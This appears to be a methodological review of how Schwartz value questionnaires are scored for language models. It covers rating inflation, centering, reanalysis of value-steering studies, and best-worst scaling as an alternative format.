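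In *Plausible but Not Valid*, alpha was even higher than the human value in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, with a median difference of .05. Of the pairs of subscales that the researchers could check, 67% were too highly correlated in the models' answers to count as separate, compared with 33% in the human data. If the same happened on a value questionnaire, scores on related values would be more strongly correlated across personas than across real people.

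Reporting item variance alongside alpha shows when simulated answers vary less than human ones. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, reports alpha together with the average correlation between items and the average item variance. A high correlation with a low variance means that the answers move together within a narrow range, whereas human answers can reach the same alpha with more variety.

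### Do personas raise the mean rating?

Few studies publish a model's mean rating on a value questionnaire both with and without a persona, so researchers have only partly documented rating inflation on these inventories. Centered scores do set limits on it. No raw score can be below 1 or above 6, and a raw score is the centered score plus the mean rating, so:

1 − lowest centered score ≤ mean rating ≤ 6 − highest centered score

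In Rozen and colleagues' results for Gemini Pro at temperature 0, the average centered scores with names range from −3.09 to +1.68, so the average mean rating must be between 4.09 and 4.32. With value anchors, the scores range from −2.19 to +1.93, so the average mean rating must be between 3.19 and 4.07. The type of persona therefore affects the mean rating, which is at least slightly lower with value anchors. The published tables omit the scores for the basic prompt, so they don't show whether either type of persona raised or lowered the ratings overall.

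These limits also show that not every model avoids the low end of the scale on value items. With names, Gemini Pro scored lowest on power over resources. Its raw average there was at most 1.23, so it must have answered "not like me at all" to most of those items.

For GPT-4 the limits are too wide to be useful. With names at temperature 0, six values share an average centered score of +0.66, probably because the model gave their items the same number in nearly every run. GPT-4's mean rating would be 4.34 if that number was 5, and 5.34 if it was 6. The centered scores fit both means, and anyone studying rating inflation would need to know which is correct.

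On other topics, simulated people have scored both higher and lower than real people. Song and Hong's personas claimed more digital skill than the adults they represented, while the simulated Lithuanian employees answered about half a point lower than the real ones. Compression could contribute to both results. Avoiding the lowest answer raises the average for a group in which many people would choose it, and staying near the middle lowers the average where most people answer above the middle. Neither study shows how adding a persona changes a model's own mean rating.

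The closest evidence on values comes from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. *Probable but Not Valid* cites earlier work in which models' answers to it varied too little and had a bias that changed from topic to topic. If a model exaggerates how religious a persona is but not how ambitious it is, centering the scores does not remove the difference.

### Answering for a particular person

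A model can also answer for someone who has filled in the same questionnaire, so the two sets of answers can be compared item by item. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a chatbot for about a month. They instructed the chatbot to behave like a curious friend, without mentioning values in the instructions. The participants completed the PVQ-RR, and a language model answered all 57 items for them using only the chat logs.

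The model gave the same rating as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The rank correlation for the 19 values was about .58. Rank correlation ignores a constant shift in ratings, so if the model had rated everything exactly one point too high, it would have had no exact matches but a perfect rank correlation for each person. Neither the match rates nor the correlation shows whether the model's mean rating was higher or lower than the participants'.

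Participants also compared two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, without knowing which was which. Of the 20 participants, 15 preferred the chart based on their own answers. One who preferred the model's chart said that Koreans tend to pick something in the middle, and that if she took the survey again she might answer in a more opinionated way, as the model had. Her own ratings may have been compressed toward the middle of the scale, so a difference between a model's answers and a person's is not always the model's error.

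The model made some of its mistakes by assuming that participants didn't care about values they hadn't mentioned. One participant had not discussed national security, and the model rated it 2 for him, while he had rated it 5. Another participant rated caring for nature 6, and the model gave it 2. Mistakes like these lower the mean rating rather than inflate it.

Centering would correct them only if the chats neglected every value equally, but just 6% of the topics that the researchers extracted from the chats concerned culture, compared with 23% for people and 22% for lifestyle. This may be one reason the model underestimated tradition. Using people's own answers avoids the problem of values that the chats don't mention. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) did this in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, where they used 152 centered PVQ profiles to personalize a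 model's advice. They evaluated the advice itself, so their results contain no mean rating for the model.

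## Steering experiments rescored with and without centering

Few steering studies report how scores on the other values changed, but readers need this to tell a real gain in the target value from rating inflation.

The simplest way to steer a model is to prompt it. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, told GPT-4o which value to hold, while Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, asked an open model for replies that fit a named value. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, asked ten models to embrace or reject a value. Other researchers alter the model's internal computation. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, added a fixed pattern to the activations, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, increased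 or decreased the activations of individual neurons. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared prompting, activation steering and further training.

| Study | Steering method | Instrument | Score reported | Changes published for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, *Value Portrait* | Prompt | Ratings of replies to real questions | Centered | All ten values |
| Han and colleagues, *Dual Mechanisms* | Activations | PVQ-40 and PVQ-RR | Raw | Target |
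| Su and colleagues | Neurons | Written answers, rated 1–5 by a model | Raw | Target |
| Abbo and Belpaeme | Prompt | Dialogue replies, labeled by a classifier | Success score from 0 to 1 | Target |
| Kim and colleagues | Mainly prompt | Replies ranked against reference texts | Change from the unsteered reply | Target, and values steered together |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Prompt, activations, training | Advice, rated for 19 values by a model | Match with a person's centered profile | Target and other values, for prompting only |

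### Value Portrait with every value weighted equally

Each item in *Value Portrait* shows a real question from a chatbot conversation or an advice forum and one possible reply. The model rates how similar the reply is to its own thoughts, on the PVQ's six-point scale. Han and colleagues let an item count toward a value only if people's ratings of the reply correlated at .3 or more with their scores for that value on the 21-item PVQ. They gave the model three wordings of the instructions, each with the answer options in both orders, and averaged the results to reduce the effect of any tendency to choose options by their position.

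The researchers steered GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by adding a short profile to the prompt. To steer it toward power, for instance, they wrote that the model valued power and added a one-sentence definition. This raised the model's score for power by 0.55 and its score for achievement, a neighboring value on Schwartz's circle, by 0.49. Its score for universalism, on the opposite side of the circle, fell by 1.10.

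These changes are already centered, because the benchmark's scoring subtracts the model's average response over all items. The ten changes for a given prompt still don't add up to zero, because the values have unequal numbers of items (the best-covered value has 3.7 times as many as the least covered) and one item can count toward several values. The recalculation below subtracts the average of the ten published changes, so that every value has the same weight. Raw scores would give the same recalculated figures, since any amount already subtracted from all ten values drops out.

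| Steered toward | Target, published | Average of all ten changes | Target, recalculated | Same value under the other nine prompts, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.66 | +0.15 | +0.51 | −0.31 |
| Benevolence | +0.11 | +0.16 | −0.05 | −0.37 |
| Conformity | +0.38 | +0.08 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Tradition | +0.70 | +0.02 | +0.68 | −0.03 |
| Security | +0.56 | +0.13 | +0.43 | +0.37 |
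| Power | +0.55 | −0.12 | +0.67 | −0.15 |
| Achievement | +0.19 | +0.06 | +0.13 | −0.06 |
| Hedonism | +0.77 | −0.14 | +0.91 | −0.09 |
| Stimulation | +0.33 | −0.03 | +0.36 | −0.22 |
| Self-direction | +0.48 | +0.03 | +0.45 | +0.26 |

Only the second column contains figures that Han and colleagues published. The others are recalculated from their full table.

Most conclusions hold after rescoring. The power prompt still raises power (+0.67) and achievement (+0.61) and lowers universalism (−0.99). When each value is targeted by its own prompt, the gain in universalism shrinks by almost a quarter and the gain in hedonism grows. Benevolence is the only targeted value whose gain turns into a loss, and that gain was already small.

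Centering weakens some of the evidence that neighboring values rise together. Han and colleagues cite conformity and tradition as such a pair, but with centering, the change in tradition under the conformity prompt goes from +0.06 to −0.02. Tradition's gain under the security prompt also drops, from +0.17 to +0.04. The tradition prompt still raises conformity by 0.73, so only that prompt now supports the link between conformity and tradition.

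With or without centering, the targeted value gained the most in only four of the ten cases: universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction. The achievement prompt raised self-direction by 0.63 and achievement by just 0.19. Under the benevolence prompt, five other values gained more than benevolence did, and security gained by far the most (+1.08).

Han and colleagues conclude from this last result that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. The last column of the table suggests another explanation. Benevolence fell by an average of 0.37 when the target was one of the other nine values, so the benevolence prompt kept it about 0.3 points higher than the other prompts did. Security, by contrast, gained 0.43 when it was the target and 0.37 when it wasn't, so the word "security" in the prompt accounts for very little of its apparently solid gain.

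Perhaps any profile has this effect on GPT-4o. The same researchers also gave it 25 demographic profiles, such as being male, aged 60 to 79, or Hindu. All of them lowered benevolence (by 0.45 on average) and raised security (by 0.33 on average) compared with GPT-4o without a profile. The benevolence prompt uses the same profile format, so any increase it caused had to exceed that drop to show up as a gain. The format doesn't explain everything, since security rose much more under the benevolence prompt than under a typical demographic profile. But a low score on the target value is poor evidence that the model misunderstands it.

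Centering does not remove this kind of off-target change, because a profile that raises security and lowers benevolence changes the relative priorities of the values. The right control is a prompt of the same form that names a different value or no value. *Value Portrait* allows this comparison because it reports the changes in all ten values for each of the ten prompts.

The table cannot show whether GPT-4o also rated everything higher once it had a profile, because the benchmark's scoring removed any such rise before the changes were published. Recovering it would require the average response before and after steering.

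### When only the target's gain is known

*Dual Mechanisms* has the opposite gap. It reports raw questionnaire scores, which would still include any general rise, but only for the value being steered, so readers can't tell whether the other values' scores rose too.

Han and colleagues asked whether a model expresses a value in the same way unprompted as when a prompt tells it to. They collected answers to 26,334 real user questions under both conditions, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, they subtracted the average activations for answers without the value from the average for answers with it. This gave an "intrinsic" vector from the unprompted answers and a "prompted" vector from the others, each a direction inside the model associated with the value. To steer the model, they added one of these vectors, multiplied by a chosen strength,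 at every word it processed.

On the English questionnaires, Qwen2.5-7B's scores rose by an average of 1.86 points with intrinsic vectors and 2.44 with prompted ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper describes these figures as averages over ten values. Its appendix uses the term "target value score" and shows a separate experiment for each steered value, so each figure averages ten experiments, each scored only on the value it steered, rather than all ten scores after each intervention.

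How much of the 2.44 points is a change in priorities depends on the nine values left out. With ten equally weighted values, the centered gain is 0.9 times the difference between the target's rise and the average rise of the others:

| Average raw change in the other nine values | Raw gain of the target | Centered gain of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.44 | +2.20 |
| +1.50 | +2.44 | +0.85 |
| +2.44 | +2.44 | 0 |

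All three rows would produce the same published result. (The first section on centering worked through the converse case, in which different raw changes produced equal centered gains.)

In a test at a slightly higher strength, intrinsic vectors raised the average target score from 2.92 to 5.35, a gain of 2.43, and prompted vectors raised it to 5.76, a gain of 2.84. A vector that made the model answer "very much like me" to every portrait would have raised every target score to 6, a larger average gain of 3.08, without making the model prefer any value over another.

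How the researchers chose where to intervene adds to the problem. They tried the vectors at different layers, the successive stages of the model's computation, and kept the layer with the highest average questionnaire score for the target. By this measure, a layer that raises all ratings does just as well as one that raises the target alone. They also limited the steering strength so that the model lost less than five points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but a model can keep its knowledge and still rate every portrait too high.

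Han and colleagues found that values with higher scores before steering gained less. The correlation between starting score and gain was −.66 for intrinsic vectors and −.74 for prompted vectors. They reasonably attribute this to the top of the scale, which leaves high scores less room to rise, but general inflation of the scores would produce a similar pattern. If steering brought every score to 6, the gain would be 6 minus the starting score, and the correlation would be −1.

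Some of the results look like a general change in how a model answers. With Llama 3.1 8B and the Chinese questionnaires, prompted vectors raised their target values by an average of 1.36 points at strength 2 and lowered them by 1.71 at strength 4. With Qwen2.5-1.5B in Korean, strength 4 lowered them by 2.55. Each of the ten vectors was meant to raise a different value, so if they acted only on those values, they would be unlikely to lower them by that much on average. More likely, strong steering disrupted the models' use of the scale. These results show that the interventions can shift ratings for reasons other than the intended value, though they don't prove that the gains in the main experiment had the same cause.

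When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from the prompted vector for the same value, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of .48 (0 means unrelated and 1 identical). They interpret the shared direction as a tendency to comply with instructions. It could also account for part of the 0.58-point advantage of prompted over intrinsic vectors in English, if compliance makes the model more likely to answer "like me" to any portrait. Steering the model with only the shared direction and giving it the whole questionnaire would test this.

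On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores power-seeking behavior, power vectors raised the power-seeking score by 7% to 11%, and benevolence vectors lowered it by about 3%. A single general shift can't move the same score in both directions, so this is good evidence that the vectors carry information about particular values and don't merely push the model toward high ratings. How much of the questionnaire gain comes from that information is unknown.

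Scoring free text instead of ratings still requires scores for the other values. Abbo and Belpaeme had Wizard-Vicuna-13B, an open model without the usual safety training, continue 1,000 dialogues. A classifier then labeled whether each dialogue expressed the target value before and after the reply. Replies that add or keep the value score higher than those that lose it or never express it. The average score over the ten values rose from 0.57 with a neutral instruction to 0.83 when the instruction named the target value, and each value's score rose.

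The neutral instruction is a useful control. The classifier found security in 321 of the original dialogues, in 529 after neutral replies and in 876 after replies meant to express security. So 208 of the 555 additional cases appeared without any steering. The control doesn't show whether the security instruction also made replies express benevolence or achievement more often. A model that writes more earnestly whenever someone mentions values would score higher on all ten target values. Abbo and Belpaeme leave the effects on other values to future work. Also, only 51% of their classifier's security labels were correct on a standard test set.

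Su and colleagues instead used random neurons as a control. To steer a model toward one of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, they amplified neurons that were active more often when the model followed a description of a value than when it followed a description of the opposite, and suppressed neurons with the reverse pattern. They then had a model rate each answer from 1 to 5 on the group they were steering. Editing the same number of random neurons barely changed the ratings, so it isn't true that any disturbance to the network raises the score. The selected neurons could still raise the scores of all four groups, which could be tested by rating every answer on all four.

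### Asking for more of a value and for less

A general shift is easier to detect if researchers steer the same value in both directions. The calculation is the same as for forward and reverse-keyed items, with the instruction reversed instead of the item. Half the difference between the two score changes is the effect of steering, and half their sum is the shift common to both prompts. If a model's score changes by +3 when it is asked for more of a value and by −1 when it is asked for less, the effect is 2 and the shift is +1, but steering only upward would have suggested an effect of 3.

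Kim and colleagues used such targets in *VALUEFLOW*. They told models to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, and labeled these levels +2, +1, −1 and −2. The experiment covered 32 values, including Schwartz's, and 500 questions. A judge model scored each reply from −10 to 10 by ranking it among reference texts of known intensity. The result was the change in score from the model's unsteered reply.

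Phi-4's and Claude 4 Sonnet's scores barely changed, especially when the models were asked to reject benevolence or universalism. Scores for Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed most, in both directions, and the other four models were in between. When the prompt contained sample texts by someone with the desired attitude instead of a description, the order of the models stayed the same but the largest changes were smaller.

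The effect of steering also differed by value. Hedonism scores rose when models were steered toward hedonism but fell little when they were steered away from it. Security scores showed the reverse pattern, since most models already expressed security strongly and had little room to go up. Conformity scores hardly moved in either direction. Half the sum of the two changes would be positive for hedonism and negative for security, but there is no reason to think that either result comes from a general shift, because a limit at one end of the scale also produces uneven changes.

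Comparing several values helps separate these explanations. A constant upward shift should make the half-sum positive for every value with room to move, while a ceiling should make it negative only for values that start high. One shift common to all prompts therefore cannot easily explain the mixed pattern that Kim and colleagues report. A target-only study that asked for increases would have shown that steering worked well for hedonism and poorly for security, but not that models can easily be made to express less security.

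However, two-way targets cancel a general shift in ratings only if the shift is the same in both conditions. If a model rates everything higher when told to value something and everything lower when told to reject it, half the difference between the conditions includes that general shift as part of the effect. The neuron edits by Su and colleagues also worked in both directions and have the same weakness. Only the scores for other values can show whether this has happened.

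Kim and colleagues come closer to this by steering five values in one prompt, with one target at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2. A general shift in all values cannot satisfy opposite targets. The value at +2 mostly determined the outcome, and the values that the model was told to reject usually weakened without turning into opposition. With universalism at +2 and benevolence at −2, for example, benevolence ended up closer to neutral than requested. When universalism was at +2, conformity could fall even if its target was positive. A conflict between universalism and conformity would produce that fall, but a general rise in all values would not.

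These scores can't be centered in the usual way because Kim and colleagues fitted the scale separately for each value. One point of power is therefore not the same amount as one point of benevolence, and an average over values would mix different units. A study using this kind of instrument has to compare each value's scores, on that value's own scale, across prompts that name different values.

They also found that methods that alter activations gave only limited control, whereas *Dual Mechanisms* reported gains of about two points. Inflated questionnaire ratings are one possible reason for the difference, but the models and instruments also differ. *Dual Mechanisms* points to some effect of the format. Intrinsic vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's English ratings by an average of 37% of the rating scale's range, but by only 10% of the 0-to-10 range when the model answered the same portraits in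 free text and GPT-4o scored the answers.

### Matching priorities instead of levels

Centering can also define the target of steering. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted a model to give advice that reflects the priorities of the person asking. They had PVQ-RR answers from 959 people in the United States and selected 152 centered profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each of the 19 values.

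If one person has a mean rating of 5 and rates security 5, and another has a mean rating of 3 and rates security 4, their centered scores for security are 0 and +1. The method should emphasize security for the second person and not for the first, even though the first rated it higher. This suits advice about dilemmas because, as Schwartz explains in his churchgoing example, a choice between conflicting values depends on their relative importance.

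For each question, a classifier judged whether each value was irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1). The system multiplied this number by the person's centered score and took the two highest results as targets. It also told the model which relevant values the person cared about less than average. Raw scores are never negative, so they have no natural point separating the values a person cares about from those they care less about.

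The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on dilemmas written by a language model, such as choices between two conflicting values. In the activation condition, they added vectors for the two targets. In the training condition, they used a small add-on module for each value, trained to prefer replies that express it. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each relevant value. The main measure was the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's profile.

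| Method | Rank correlation with the profile | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | .131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with age, gender, politics and ethnicity | .133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | .292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with the selected values | .372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | .336 | 3.46 |
| Training | .377 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | .478 | 3.16 |
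| Training and selected values in the prompt | .522 | 3.41 |

Because the measure was rank correlation, a method could not improve its result by making the advice sound more committed to every value. Prompting with a few selected values did about as well as training alone, and combining the two worked best. Demographic details were almost useless. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where only prompting was possible, the selected values again did better than the full profile (.354 against .214).

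The better match came with somewhat weaker reasoning, according to a GPT-4o judge. Human readers saw a smaller decline. They gave the unpersonalized advice 4.10 and the best-matching method 3.88, while GPT-4o gave them 3.97 and 3.41 in the same comparison.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, are the hardest to steer toward, and suggest that these values run against the model's caring and cautious defaults. This is true of the advice after steering. When people were grouped by their top value, the worst-matched of the 19 groups under the best method rose from a correlation of −.04 to .41, a gain of .45. The best-matched group rose from .24 to .61, a gain of .37. Steering therefore moved the worst-matched group at least as far, and the model's starting point accounts for much of the remaining gap.

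A correlation still doesn't show which values changed, so the researchers asked 51 people to rate from 1 to 6 how strongly pieces of advice expressed particular values.

| Values rated | Without personalization | Selected values in the prompt | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

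The target values rose and the others did not change, so a general rise in scores cannot explain the gain. The gain was less than a fifth of a point, although the method nearly tripled the rank correlation. Small changes in emphasis can reorder values that start close together. People did not rate the values in advice from activation steering or training, so it is unknown whether those methods are equally selective.

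## Ranking and best-worst formats

Centering corrects for scale use after the respondent has answered. A questionnaire can instead drop the rating scale and have respondents compare values directly. The simplest way is to ask them to rank the whole list. However, people often struggle to rank more than seven items, according to *Review of Best-Worst Scaling Method*, and their rankings of long lists tend to change when they repeat the task. Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere invented in 1988, breaks the list into small sets. In each set, the respondent picks only the most and least important items.

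### From picks to scores

In a balanced design, every item appears equally often, and so does every pair of items. Soutar (2021), in *Using Best-Worst Scaling to measure all sorts of things*, gives the usual score:

score = (picks as most important − picks as least important) / number of appearances

A score of +1 means that the respondent picked the item as most important every time it appeared, and a score of −1 means that they picked it as least important every time. An item scores 0 if the respondent never picked it, or picked it equally often as most and as least important.

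Seven values can be arranged in seven sets of three so that each value appears three times and appears with every other value exactly once. Suppose a model ranks them in the order benevolence, universalism, self-direction, security, achievement, hedonism, power, and always chooses according to that ranking.

| Set | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, universalism, self-direction | Benevolence | Self-direction |
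| Benevolence, security, achievement | Benevolence | Achievement |
| Benevolence, hedonism, power | Benevolence | Power |
| Universalism, security, hedonism | Universalism | Hedonism |
| Universalism, achievement, power | Universalism | Power |
| Self-direction, security, power | Self-direction | Power |
| Self-direction, achievement, hedonism | Self-direction | Hedonism |

Self-direction appears three times and is picked as most important twice and least important once, so its score is (2 − 1)/3, or +0.33. Security is never picked and scores 0. The seven scores are evenly spaced from +1 for benevolence to −1 for power.

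Larger sets yield more comparisons per question. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that if a respondent sees four items, A, B, C and D, and picks A as most important and D as least, the answer determines five of the six possible comparisons. Only the order of B and C remains unknown, and other sets can determine it.

### Distortions that cancel, and a real change that cancels with them

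The section on centering described a rating as a shift plus a stretch times the true importance. Neither the shift nor the stretch changes which items a model picks as best and worst, so a model that would rate everything a point too high, or exaggerate all its ratings, makes the same picks as one that would do neither. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) explains that picking a best and a worst item implies only that the gap between these two is larger than the gap between any other two in the set. Adding the same amount to every item leaves all the gaps unchanged, and multiplying every item by the same positive number leaves the largest gap the largest.

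Best-worst picks also hide a real and equal rise in concern for every value. If the model in the example came to care one point more about all seven values, it would make the same 14 picks. Ratings reflect a respondent's average concern mixed with scale use, but best-worst picks reflect neither, so a researcher needs a different instrument to find out whether a model cares more about everything.

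The stretch cancels completely only if the respondent picks without error. Statistical models of choice usually assume that the chance of picking an item is proportional to the exponential of its importance. If two values are one point apart, the respondent picks the more important one 73% of the time. If the gap doubles, that rises to 88%, and the scores move further from zero. Best-worst scaling thus removes exaggeration in how a model uses numbers, but a model that becomes more decisive still gets more extreme scores. Lowering the temperature can also make scores more extreme, so researchers should keep it constant when they compare a model before and after steering.

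### Steering one value lowers others

In each set, the model picks one value as most important and one as least important, so the scores in a balanced design always sum to zero, as centered scores do. But when one value's score rises, the two kinds of score distribute the offsetting drop differently among the other values. In the table below, steering raises the importance of power from 1.6 to 4.4 and changes nothing else.

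| Value | True importance | Centered, before | Centered, after | Best-worst, before | Best-worst, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | +1.8 | +1.4 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Universalism | 4.6 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Self-direction | 4.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| Security | 3.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Achievement | 3.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| Hedonism | 2.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
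| Power | 1.6, then 4.4 | −2.0 | +0.4 | −1.00 | +0.33 |

Centering lowers the scores of the other six values by 0.4 each. The best-worst scores fall only for the four values that power overtook. Someone who saw only the best-worst scores might conclude that steering toward power had reduced the model's support for self-direction but not for universalism, although its support for both is unchanged.

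Small changes can also leave the scores unchanged. If power had risen only from 1.6 to 2.5, it would still be in last place, and a model that picks without error would have the same scores as before. Best-worst scaling also has a ceiling. Benevolence is already picked as best in every set, so steering the model toward it could not raise its score. This matters for language models, which often put benevolence near the top before any steering.

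### Distortions that remain

Social desirability does not cancel, because it affects some items more than others. Suppose the steered model understates the importance of power because wanting power sounds bad, and answers as if it were 2.4 instead of 4.4. Power then drops below hedonism and is picked as least important in every set that includes it, so its score falls from +0.33 to −1. A respondent can pick the more admirable value in a set as easily as rate it higher, so *Review of Best-Worst Scaling Method* goes too far in repeating the claim that the sets give respondents no opportunity to distort their true choice.

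A preference for a position in the list can also look like a set of value priorities. The sets in the first table list the values in the model's order of preference, so a model that ignored the content and always picked the first item as most important and the last as least important would get exactly the same scores, from +1 for benevolence to −1 for power. If every value appears equally often in each position, such a model scores 0 on every value. Even then, a model that follows position only some of the time will score closer to 0 than it would if it answered by content alone.

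### Best-worst surveys of Schwartz's values in people

In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere compared the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) with a best-worst version in an online panel in Western Australia, randomly assigning 202 people to the SVS and 404 to the best-worst version. The best-worst version presented each value as a group of three SVS terms, such as "successful, capable, ambitious". Its main design had 11 sets of six values, with each value in six sets and each pair of values together in three. The paper refers to ten values, but this design requires 11. Soutar's later slides split universalism into social concern and care for nature, which makes 11.

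The best-worst version took 12 minutes less on average. Both formats put benevolence first and stimulation, tradition and power last. The ratings hardly distinguished the values in between. Universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all averaged 4.36, but their best-worst scores ranged from +0.06 for security to +0.18 for self-direction.

Lee and colleagues also compared how well the formats reproduced the order of the values around Schwartz's circle. The rank correlation with the theoretical order was .99 for best-worst scores and .73 for raw ratings. Centered ratings fitted the circle better than raw ones in Borg and Bardi's samples, so some of the best-worst advantage may come from making the scores relative rather than from the format.

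The results for behavior support that reading. Participants reported how often they did 20 things, each meant to express one value. A good measure should rarely link a value to behavior that expresses a distant one. Excluding neighboring values, raw ratings produced 55 significant correlations of this kind and best-worst scores produced eight. But when Lee and colleagues statistically removed each person's mean rating and average level of activity, the ratings produced only seven. The best-worst group was also twice as large, which makes weak correlations easier to detect, so the difference between seven and eight is not evidence that the adjusted ratings are better.

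Lee and colleagues conclude that best-worst scores performed as well as corrected ratings "without any loss of information". This is true only in the sense that the best-worst format doesn't record a person's general level of concern, so that information isn't there to lose.

Evidence is mixed on whether best-worst scores find groups that ratings miss. Soutar describes surveys of travelers and young adults in China and the United States that used the SVS and the best-worst survey he, Lee and Louviere published in 2008. The ratings divided people into groups that gave more or less importance to all the values. The best-worst scores produced four groups in each country, which favored self-enhancement, openness to change, universalism, or values centered on one's own group, such as benevolence and conformity. Centered ratings would have been a fairer comparison, because no group can be above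 average on everything once each person's mean is zero. In Lee, Soutar and colleagues, *Schwartz Values Clusters and Tourists’ Activities*, the two formats gave very similar four-group solutions.

Soutar also reports a survey in which service managers judged the importance of ten business strategies. All 45 correlations between their ratings were positive, from .14 to .75, while those between their best-worst scores ran from −.31 to .14. Soutar takes this as a sign that the best-worst format overcame acquiescence. But scores that sum to zero correlate negatively on average, so negative correlations would have appeared even if nobody had acquiesced.

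Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, including Schwartz, extended best-worst scaling to the 19 refined values in *Testing and extending Schwartz refined value theory using a best-worst scaling approach* (2019). Until then, support for the refined theory had depended on one instrument, the PVQ-RR. Three studies with 784, 439 and 383 participants supported the same circle of values, along with an additional value, animal welfare. The third study compared the new scores with PVQ-RR ratings and with behavior, and found that the scores measured the intended values and kept them distinct. It also found that people gave similar answers when they retook the survey. The agreement between the two formats is reassuring about both because they don't share a response scale.

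In *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures*, Lee, Soutar and colleagues compared how two broad value dimensions related to what people wanted from a holiday. Across four countries, best-worst scaling produced more significant correlations than rating scales. Together with the behavior results, this suggests that best-worst scores predict better than raw ratings, but not that they predict better than centered ratings.

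The clearest evidence on reliability comes from outside value research. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had people judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were, using best-worst scaling and ratings, with the same total number of judgments in each format. They split the judgments in half at random and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was .98 for best-worst scaling and .95 for ratings. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was .79 for best-worst scaling and .17 for ratings. When the same person rated the same term again, 37% of the ratings changed. Judging words differs from describing one's own values, but the result shows that comparisons can be more reliable than ratings when the items are awkward to rate.

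### Models as judges of texts

Kim and colleagues based VALUEFLOW, the framework they used in their steering experiments, on a comparison of rating and ranking by language models. For each Schwartz value, they had several models rate 10,000 texts from −10 to 10 by how strongly each text opposed or supported the value. The models also ranked texts against one another, and a statistical model converted the rankings to scores on the same scale. The last two rows of the table compare the results with human labels.

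| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flips between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded, in points | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Correct judgment of support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Correct order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

These models judged the values in texts rather than their own, and they considered one value at a time. A model might decide which of two texts supports hedonism more, but it never had to choose between hedonism and security. The experiment therefore shows that models agree more when they compare texts than when they rate them. It did not test whether a best-worst survey would describe a model's own priorities better.

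Some of the figures are also stronger evidence for ranking than others. Rankings have no natural zero point, so in their database of texts, Kim and colleagues set the average score for each value to zero and balanced supporting and opposing texts so that zero would mean roughly neutral. If they rescaled each model's rankings this way for the comparison, a tendency to score everything high could no longer make a model disagree with the others about the sign, and centering the ratings might also have removed many of the flips. The order of two texts doesn't depend on the zero point, so the rise from 77.4% to 84.2% is better evidence for ranking. That rise cuts the errors by almost a third, although some of the improvement may come from averaging over repeated comparisons of each text.

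Models can also handle best-worst sets. Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025), in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, gave three models sets of four reports by 19th-century Bavarian foresters and asked which described the most and the least abundant animals. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, people agreed with one another at .43 on average. GPT-4 agreed with people at .41 and DeepSeek-V3 at .43, but the much smaller Ministral-8B did so at only .32. A weak model's best-worst scores may therefore reflect trouble with the task as well as its priorities.

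### Models that rank values directly

Two studies had models rank values or similar priorities directly. In the larger task, *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 140 moral statements based on Schwartz's 19 values. Each model ranked all the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 240 rankings. A program then divided each ranking into nine columns of fixed sizes, from the top eight statements (+4) to the bottom eight (−4). Thirty-five people sorted the same statements into the same columns.

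Fixed columns give every respondent a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.1. This removes differences in both shift and stretch, but it also makes a respondent with no priorities appear to have strong ones. A model that cares equally about everything can give every statement the same number on a rating scale, but with fixed columns it must put eight statements at the top. Its indifference can show only as changes in the order when the sort is repeated.

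The models' consistency across repeats varied a great deal, with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B giving nearly the same ranking every time. Consistent rankings were not necessarily similar to the human ones. Rewording the prompt noticeably changed the rankings, so a model's consistency may partly depend on repeating the same prompt.

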